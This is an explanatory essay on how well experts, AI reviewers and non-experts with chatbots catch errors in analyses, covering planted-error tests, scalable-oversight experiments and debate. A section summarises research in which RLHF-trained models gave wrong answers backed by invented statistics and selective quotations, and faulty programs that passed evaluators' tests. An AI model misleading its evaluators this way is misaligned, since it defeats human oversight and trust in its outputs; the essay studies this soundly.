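Better knowledge helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, whereas favouritism helps both, so comparing applications of different quality can distinguish the two. If *B* is too large, the committee learns nothing from the recommendation and should ignore it, however much the reviewer knows.

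The draft covers almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of closeness with that of quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of close members but different numbers of permanent ones among them. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional close permanent member raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Li measured quality by counting later citations of the work that applicants had proposed, which many of them published even without the grant.

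Reviewers' knowledge outweighed their favouritism overall. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The loss is modest, and citations are a rough measure of quality, but the estimate counts against choosing reviewers mainly for their distance from the work.

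In an experiment at an American medical school, evaluators showed the opposite bias and gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly gave each of 142 researchers 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, without the applicants' names. Near and distant evaluators differed by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large given that scores otherwise had a standard deviation of 1.7. Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals.

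Boudreau and colleagues think that people who know a subject notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are problems. For example, anyone can understand why a cure would be valuable, but only someone who has worked with the relevant cells may know that they die within a day. If this explanation is right, specialists score proposals more harshly because they notice more problems. But the researchers had no list of true faults to compare with the scores, so the experiment can't rule out that specialists were simply harder to please.

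The two results may be less contradictory than they look. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and had a stake in which areas got money, whereas the evaluators at the medical school saw no names. Li also saw only each committee's final score, because the NIH destroys the individual ones, so a member could have scored an application strictly and still argued for it in the meeting. But anonymity can't be the whole explanation. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) looked at 1,450 ordinary reviews in which reviewers knew the applicants' names. Those who knew the field best were again often the harshest, according to Krisch's *Tough Crowd*.

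*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that experts picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed with each other slightly more than general panel members did. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Consistent strictness or leniency by individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. Low agreement isn't proof of poor reviewing, because two specialists who give different scores may each have noticed a different real problem, but it does mean that replacing one specialist with another can change the verdict.

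When an AI system writes a report, the reviewer can't be biased by being the author's colleague or rival, but can still favour a conclusion. A clinician who runs a similar nurse programme knows better than most people whether the clinic's results are plausible, but also has more reason to want the 30% fall in admissions to be true. Based on Li's figures, it still seems worth using that clinician, but the insurer should at least know about the conflict of interest.

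### What 45 scientists made of human and AI reviews

Grant scores can't show whether a particular criticism was right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the official peer reviews and from three AI systems that reviewed the same manuscripts. The systems could open the papers' supplementary files and code and search the web. The scientists, each matched to papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

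| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers were right more often than any of the AI systems, but a larger share of the AI systems' correct criticisms were important. Only GPT-5.2 clearly outscored the best human on the combined measure. Newer systems have replaced all three and may well do better.

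The instructions probably helped the AI systems on that measure, the share of criticisms that matter. They could make no more than five criticisms per paper, which encouraged them to leave out trivial ones. Human reviewers listed nearly nine on average and often included small corrections that authors find useful. The limit made it harder for the AI systems to find many errors, and Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap, but it hardly hurt the share of their criticisms that mattered. The raters were also less reliable on importance than on correctness. When a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on importance 60%.

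#### How much the reviewers overlapped

Kim and colleagues also paired the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. Two human reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in about 3% of pairs, compared with 21% for two AI systems.

Two reviewers with identical lists of five different points would match in only 5 of the 25 possible pairs, or 20%. The AI reviews contained about four points each, so a match rate of 21% means that two AI systems raised largely the same issues. Human reviews contained nine points each, and identical lists of that length would match in 11% of pairs, so the human rate of 3% is a low overlap but not a negligible one. By a more direct measure, a second human reviewer repeated about 26% of what the first had said.

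If two reviewers work independently, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also makes estimates the second reviewer's detection rate. That estimate, 26% here, is close to the roughly 30% of planted errors that *BMJ* reviewers found, but the match could be a coincidence because some of these criticisms were wrong or trivial.

A second human therefore adds much more than a second AI system with the same instructions. One AI system added about as much as another human. It repeated 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and 26% of AI criticisms were points that no human had raised. About four in five of those new points were correct. An organisation that already has a human reviewer gets more from its first AI reviewer than from its second or third.

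#### Where the AI systems lacked knowledge of the field

The scientists' written comments are the study's best evidence on the two kinds of knowledge. Among 132 comments praising the AI reviews, the largest group, 45, concerned statistics and research methods, including errors such as treating related measurements as independent. In another 28, scientists praised the systems for reading the code. One scientist admitted that he or she doesn't regularly read code because it takes too long. The AI systems also had some knowledge of the subjects, since scientists praised their technical depth in the field in 27 comments.

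The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 critical comments, was that the AI systems didn't know what a field regards as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for not publishing all the fitted values and software settings that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The specialist agreed that these were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and nobody in the field expects to see them in a paper. Another 37 comments were about AI systems reporting information as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, said that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper has eight lines explaining the correction.

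Anyone who reads the paper carefully can reject the second kind of false alarm, but rejecting the first requires someone from the field. That person's answer deserves some suspicion, because a norm can be either a sensible convention or a shared bad habit, such as evaluating programmes without a control group. A reviewer who knows the subject can identify the norm, but needs to know the method to judge whether it is sound.

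### Which planted errors AI systems still miss

Planting errors in a paper lets researchers count how many an AI reviewer misses. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The errors ranged from faulty statistics to measures that didn't measure what the paper claimed. The AI systems found nearly all of the first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting sentences that a reader would need.

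The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but adding different systems found many more. In the study of *Nature* papers, by contrast, the systems' criticisms overlapped heavily, but those systems had room for only five criticisms and probably all chose the most obvious ones. Here GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, enough to include less obvious problems.

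The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, a public plan filed before a study begins. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. People might have missed the same seven errors. The breast-screening experiments showed that human readers also have trouble with omissions, and Litvak didn't test any human reviewers.

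The commercial tool Refine.ink did well overall and was among the best at finding errors in study design, statistics and internal consistency. But it was among the worst at finding incomplete reporting, claims that a result applies more widely than it does, and errors in causal inference, which is the kind of error in the clinic report.

Tests in other fields give similar results. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test with errors planted in 74 papers from eight fields, including mathematics, genomics and econometrics. According to Litvak, the best system found 71.6% of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) covers 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, one reviewing system found far more citation errors than the other eleven because it had to retrieve each cited paper and compare it with the claim,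 and Claude found more mathematical and numerical errors when it worked as an agent than when it answered a single request. For these claims, the procedure seems to matter at least as much as the model's knowledge.

Someone then has to decide which of the AI system's comments are right. Even if GPT-5.5 used a separate comment for each planted error it caught, only about one in seven of its comments pointed to a planted error. The rest may have identified real faults in the original papers or been false alarms, and Litvak didn't check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. A reviewer who can't tell real flaws from false alarms may waste days on the comments or start ignoring them.

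All these errors were also ones a researcher could insert by changing or deleting some text, so a test of this kind can hardly include a study built entirely around the wrong question. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

### Two cases where the graders' knowledge mattered

Experiments with planted errors assume that the experimenters know the right answers, an assumption that can be wrong for difficult questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions for testing AI systems. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). Using its own literature-search system and human experts, it estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers. The exam's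 makers later ran their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Oganesson doesn't occur naturally, scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid that reacts more readily than a noble gas should. A non-chemist who checked the periodic table would have found oganesson in the noble gas column and approved the answer.

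The exam's reviewers had the right kind of knowledge, with graduate degrees in their fields, but too little time to use it. Their instructions said they didn't have to verify the full explanation for an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

Careful review became more important because the makers accepted a question only if leading AI systems got it wrong. An AI system is also marked wrong when it answers correctly but the official answer is false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have false official answers, and that AI systems answer 70% of the other 950 correctly. The filter then keeps 285 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 15%. Any organisation that sends people only the cases where an AI system and a reference answer disagree will concentrate faulty reference answers in the same way, and those cases need its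 most knowledgeable reviewers.

In the second case, the graders knew exactly what the work was for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent AI systems tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the systems met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks.

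On research tasks written by Epoch AI, AI systems tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. Few of these faults are false statements a fact-checker could mark. To recognise that a report has buried its most important result, a checker must know which results matter in the field. The AI systems were poor substitutes for such a checker because they preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch AI also set the standard and graded the work, so another organisation might have ranked the systems differently.

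### Which knowledge each claim needs

The evidence on which knowledge exposes errors is much better for some claims in the clinic report than for others.

| Claim | Knowledge that matters most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trial of a similar programme found fewer readmissions | Access to the trial for the result, the subject for "similar" | Good for the result, from tests with planted citation errors; little for "similar" |
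| Admissions fell from 800 to 560 | Programming, or an AI system that can run the code | Fairly good, though mostly from scientific papers |
| The programme caused the fall | Research design | Two trials at one journal, which measured reporting and not errors |
| Nurses did it by catching medication errors | The subject | Specialists' comments and the imitation games, without a count of errors |

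Knowledge of either the subject or the method can reveal omissions, because people notice that something is missing only if they expected it to be there. A statistician would ask about the control group, and a clinician would ask about the patients who died. An AI system can help find both kinds of omission if someone tells it what to look for, but in Litvak's test the systems didn't always check for them unprompted.

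The largest gap in this evidence is that researchers have not yet given subject experts and methods specialists the same analysis, with errors of both kinds planted in it, and counted what each group found. The errors in the *BMJ* trial were all methodological, so the trial couldn't have shown how much knowledge of a disease helps in finding errors. Grant committees produce scores, and the Spanish journal measured how well authors described their work, so neither provides a count of errors found. The detection rates for a clinician and a statistician in the earlier worked example are therefore invented.

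An insurer that already has two clinicians and can pay for one more reviewer could reasonably choose a statistician. The Spanish trial doesn't support replacing one of the clinicians with a statistician, because the statisticians in it always worked alongside two clinical reviewers.

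## Whether non-experts can check answers with a search engine or a chatbot

An insurer that can't find a statistician might ask a capable manager to check the clinic report with a search engine, or with a chatbot that explains whatever the manager doesn't understand. This is the simplest way for a non-expert to judge an analysis, and it costs far less than a specialist's time. Researchers have mostly tested this approach with exam-style questions, because these have known answers to score people against.

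### Searching the web without knowing the field

In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a search engine shouldn't be enough to answer them. People with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The figure rises to 74% after adjusting for problems they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they had unrestricted web access and averaged more than 30 minutes per question.

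Each question has four options, so someone who guessed every time would average 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, a person who knows a share *k* of the answers scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, the outsiders, who scored 34%, knew about 12% of the answers after half an hour of searching, and the specialists, who scored 65%, knew about 53%.

The specialists had set out to write questions of this kind, so the result shows that such questions exist but not how common they are in real analyses. A manager checking an analysis could look up some things within minutes, such as what "readmission" means. The outsiders also had to produce an answer themselves. Reviewing may be easier, because a reviewer starts with an answer and an explanation of it.

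AI systems have since overtaken both groups. When the test was new, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in GPQA. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI systems, dropped Diamond from its main index because the leading systems scored too high on it to be told apart. The human scores that Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists for Diamond, 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders, are from the full GPQA set. The gap must be wider on Diamond, because a question was included only if both specialists who tried it were right and most of the outsiders were wrong.

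An outsider who disagrees with a leading AI system about one of these questions is therefore probably wrong, and would score best by accepting its answers. But accepting them doesn't help a reviewer, whose job is to find the system's errors.

### People and a chatbot together

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a more hopeful result. In this early sandwiching experiment, participants could question a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. One group answered exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words and had at most five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

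| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best method of asking | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the chatbot, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Participants said it helped to ask for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer. Some asked the chatbot whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. Participants learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then searched the text for that quotation.

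The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out two others, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the AI system. This rule is reasonable, but it excludes the people the chatbot was least likely to help. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a reviewer never does. This probably made little difference to their scores, because they hardly improved during the experiment.

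The chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. For 84 of the 100 questions, the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but 19% of those answers were wrong, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 percentage points. The voting method multiplied the four participants' probabilities as if they had worked independently, but all of them had consulted the same chatbot.

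### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to find out why people had done so well. On the exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. Each extra turn lowered the odds of a right answer by about 7%, and people did best when they asked the chatbot nothing at all. This is the opposite of what we would expect if skilful questioning were the reason for their success. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger chatbot showed the same pattern.

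Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning was useless. But it fits a simpler strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the chatbot says. The second half is deference, which means accepting an answer because of its source without checking it independently.

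A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could get people. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the chatbot is right on a share *m* of the rest, together they score

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

The participants scored 57% unaided, which corresponds to *k* = 43% after allowing for guesses. With a chatbot that is also right 57% of the time, the formula gives 76%, and the participants scored 75%. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the chatbot does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. Neither assumption is quite true, but the strategy could plausibly account for most of the gain even if no one noticed a mistake by the chatbot.

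Prior knowledge can't explain the gain on the stories, because nobody knew them beforehand. Accuracy on the stories had no significant relationship with the length of the conversation. Participants could check a quotation against the text, which requires no expertise.

A reviewer who follows this strategy catches an error only if they already know the right answer. Their detection rate is therefore *k*, the share of questions they can answer on their own, and the chatbot doesn't raise it. On questions like those in GPQA, it would be about 12% for an outsider, and on questions that nobody can answer it would be zero. The detection rate also falls as AI systems improve, because more of the remaining errors are on questions the reviewer can't answer either. Yet with *k* = 43% and a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives a combined score of 97%, which an organisation could easily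 mistake for successful review.

### A test with questions that few people can answer

Recchia and colleagues next ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would hardly help. A longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. The chatbot, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

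The participants first answered alone and got 55% right. They then talked to the chatbot for about seven minutes per question, using the strategies of Bowman's participants as instructions, and got 71% right. They would have got 75% right by copying the chatbot's original answers. The half who had also read the chatbot's arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the chatbot's score. The other half scored 69%, which was significantly worse. Promising some participants a bonus had no significant effect.

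People were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. They therefore lost more correct answers through scepticism than they gained, which helps explain why they did worse than the chatbot.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well participants detected errors. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot gave the right answer this time, and a few others were slips or lucky guesses. Participants uncovered 40 errors, about one in five, by drawing out a contradiction or piecing the answer together from the chatbot's replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail with a system that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

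### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Seven minutes with a chatbot and no outside sources is a poor test of what a careful person can do, so for their main experiment Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and was paid $17.50 per question, or $840 in total.

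For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was in fact right on 75% of the questions.
3. They said again how likely each answer was.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any AI system.
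5. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One task asked participants to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 explained that the first means "cry" and the second "scream", and its guidance was to look up both words.

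Participants with the guidance got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. This difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a benefit from the guidance of more than a point or two. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, but on average they did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answer every time, which would have scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues hired the freelancers in two waves. In the first, those with guidance scored slightly but significantly lower than those without, 72% against 74%. For the second, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions, and the freelancers scored 75% with guidance and 74% without. The payments and clearer instructions may have removed the harm from guidance, but guidance still had no clear benefit.

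After 20 minutes of looking for evidence, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before they started, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research was somewhat informative.

The experiments also found no easy way to pick better judges. Participants who reported experience with medicine, law or invented languages did not do significantly better in the main experiment. Of the four reasoning tests in the earlier experiment, numeracy best predicted accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation. These results give little support to Irving and Askell's proposal to look for "superjudges", although four questions per person are far too few to identify one.

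### How research made people surer of wrong answers

The participants' accounts explain much of the result. Three participants who had accepted wrong answers gave their reasons. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI system must be right. Another researched each question in the guidance, found that everything agreed with GPT-4, and took this as confirmation. The third said they did not understand a legal question well enough to decide, and sided with the AI system because it was usually right.

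Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. The reasoning has some basis, because a failed search for objections is some evidence that an answer is right. The strength of that evidence, like that of a reviewer's approval, depends on the share of wrong answers the search would expose. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and the search never raises false alarms. Finding no objections raises the chance to 86% if the search would expose half of all wrong answers, but only to 77% if it would expose one in ten. The participants apparently treated a weak search as a strong one, and telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject.

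The guidance did little to improve the search. Recchia and colleagues showed experts the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, with its guidance for each. The experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions, or about two of the six on each list, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the guidance, so anything missing from an answer could easily be missing from its guidance too.

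The same thing could happen to a manager who checks the clinic report. The manager might find the published trial and read that medication errors often send older people to hospital and that nurses catch many such errors. All of this is true and agrees with the report, but it doesn't help the manager judge whether the patients would have improved anyway.

These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and newer systems would get many of the same questions right. Greater accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easier to find, and it gives people a better reason to defer. The two-choice format also differs from real reviewing in ways that could bias the result in either direction. It tells people what the alternative answer is, which a report doesn't, but it also lets them score 50% by guessing. The participants were laypeople, and Recchia and colleagues say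 that experts might be less prone to confirmation bias. They also say that their findings provide little evidence about more elaborate procedures, such as a debate over several turns.

Other research suggests that the pattern is common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. The second case applies to a non-expert reviewing an expert-level analysis.

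### Answers that developers have trained to win approval

The chatbots' wrong answers described so far were ordinary mistakes. Developers also train AI systems on human approval, which may make mistakes harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the model to score well with that program. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the model can score higher by becoming more convincing.

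In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people could judge answers from two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. Another ten, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and were allowed to run it. Evaluators weren't told whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

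| Task and source of the ratings | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements that were wrong, before | All judgements that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, ratings for this task | 41% | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| Texts, general ratings of chatbots | 47% | 70% | 41% | 48% |
| Programs, simple automatic tests | 30% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. The share of faulty programs that the programmers caught fell from 70% to 52%. They spent slightly more time on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the drop.

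Training had changed the models' answers in ways that defeated the evaluators' shortcuts. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotations. Faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on a few simple tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the much larger set that came with the problem.

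This study has since come under serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the study's training code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions about them became unanswerable. The program that scored the answers was never given the texts, so the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

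The three researchers fixed these problems for the version with general ratings and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer became less accurate as it gained approval. They didn't repeat the work with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. The original effect didn't return, so the cuts alone can't explain that effect.

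Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many developers cut long texts this way, and that the team had withheld the texts on purpose because real evaluators have no time to check long sources. But the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for what reviewers can detect. Regardless of how the models became more persuasive, human reviewers accepted many more wrong answers once those answers were well argued. The programmers had the relevant skill and still missed about half of the faulty programs.

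### AI-written help for the person who checks

A reviewer can also ask a second AI system to criticise the first one's work. Whether this helps depends partly on what the reviewer sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. People recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking, judged whether each sentence was accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7%.

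But the AI fact-checker also estimated its confidence in each verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending people only these sentences and accepting the fact-checker's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone. This form of learning to defer worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong.

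Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI fact-checker's output to help with the difficult sentences. People who saw its full reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences where the verdict was correct, compared with 71% without help. But they did significantly worse than people working alone when the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Showing only search results and selected quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI fact-checker was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong (64%, compared with 61.5% without help). When a majority vote of people with this help decided the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. People had to judge whether a quotation supported a sentence, which takes careful reading but usually no training in the subject.

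In a later round, after the same pool of people had gained practice, their accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and people who saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than people without help. An organisation that gives its reviewers an AI assistant would therefore need to keep testing whether it helps them.

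Facts that can be looked up are the easiest claims to check with a search engine or chatbot. In the clinic report, a manager could use quotations to confirm what the published trial found. For the claim that the programme caused the fall in admissions, a criticism such as "there is no control group" would be useful, but the manager would have to judge whether it matters.

Evidence on AI-written criticisms comes mainly from people who already know the subject. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), expert graders marked mathematical proofs written by AI systems. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them a summary of possible problems written by another AI system, o4-mini. The graders said they found errors faster and more accurately with it, but this was their own impression. Jain and colleagues mention a test in which CriticGPT, an AI system that writes critiques, outperformed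 individual people, but people who used it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Experts don't reliably catch an AI critic's mistakes either. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a group of AI systems that rate teaching videos. Experts who checked the ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives but 40% of the false negatives, which fits the evidence from breast screening that omissions are harder to notice.

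False alarms are a particular problem for people who lack the relevant knowledge. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested AI systems on scientific papers and found that only 3% of the leading systems' general criticisms were clearly false. For criticisms of the mathematics, the figure was 30% in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. Someone who can't follow the mathematics has no good way to tell which of these objections are valid, and would have to pass them on to someone who can.

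## Whether hearing two AI systems argue helps non-expert judges

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment heard only GPT-4's side of each question, so they had to think of the objections themselves. In a debate, a second AI system supplies the objections. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time.

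### Missing a text and missing expertise

In the earliest experiments, the debaters had a long story that the judge couldn't read. Short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that AI debaters helped both people and weaker AI judges, and that the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

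Debate can easily help a judge who hasn't seen the text. A debater quotes the relevant sentence, software confirms that it is in the story, and the judge can read it as well as the debater can. Missing expertise is harder to make up for, because the judge may already have the evidence. An insurer's manager can see every number in the clinic report, but quoting those numbers again won't explain why the lack of a control group matters.

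Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but worse than judges who had the article. On questions where the debaters had no extra text, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped a little or not at all.

Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also tried open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it chooses. Judges were as likely to accept its wrong choices as its right ones. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones.

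A team at New York University tried to test whether debate between AI systems helps people who lack expertise. It gave five non-programmers a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked them which output the function produced. In some sessions two AI systems argued for different outputs, and in others a single system argued for one output chosen at random. The test required systems that could mislead people when arguing for the wrong output, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus mostly couldn't. They argued badly for wrong outputs on easy questions, and on harder ones even the system with the right output made too many mistakes. The judges did so well with a single adviser that the team considered the test invalid and dropped it after two pilots of 20 sessions each. The project is therefore weak evidence for or against debate.

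### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on subjects that most of them knew little about. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and black hole images, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, able to do a billion billion calculations per second. The false one was that Frontier was the first petascale computer, which would make it about a thousand times slower.

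Each judge first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that exascale computers exist or that nobody has built one yet. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The judges weren't allowed to look anything up.

The study included 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Of those 92, 41.3% were right before reading a debate and 57.6% were right afterward. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

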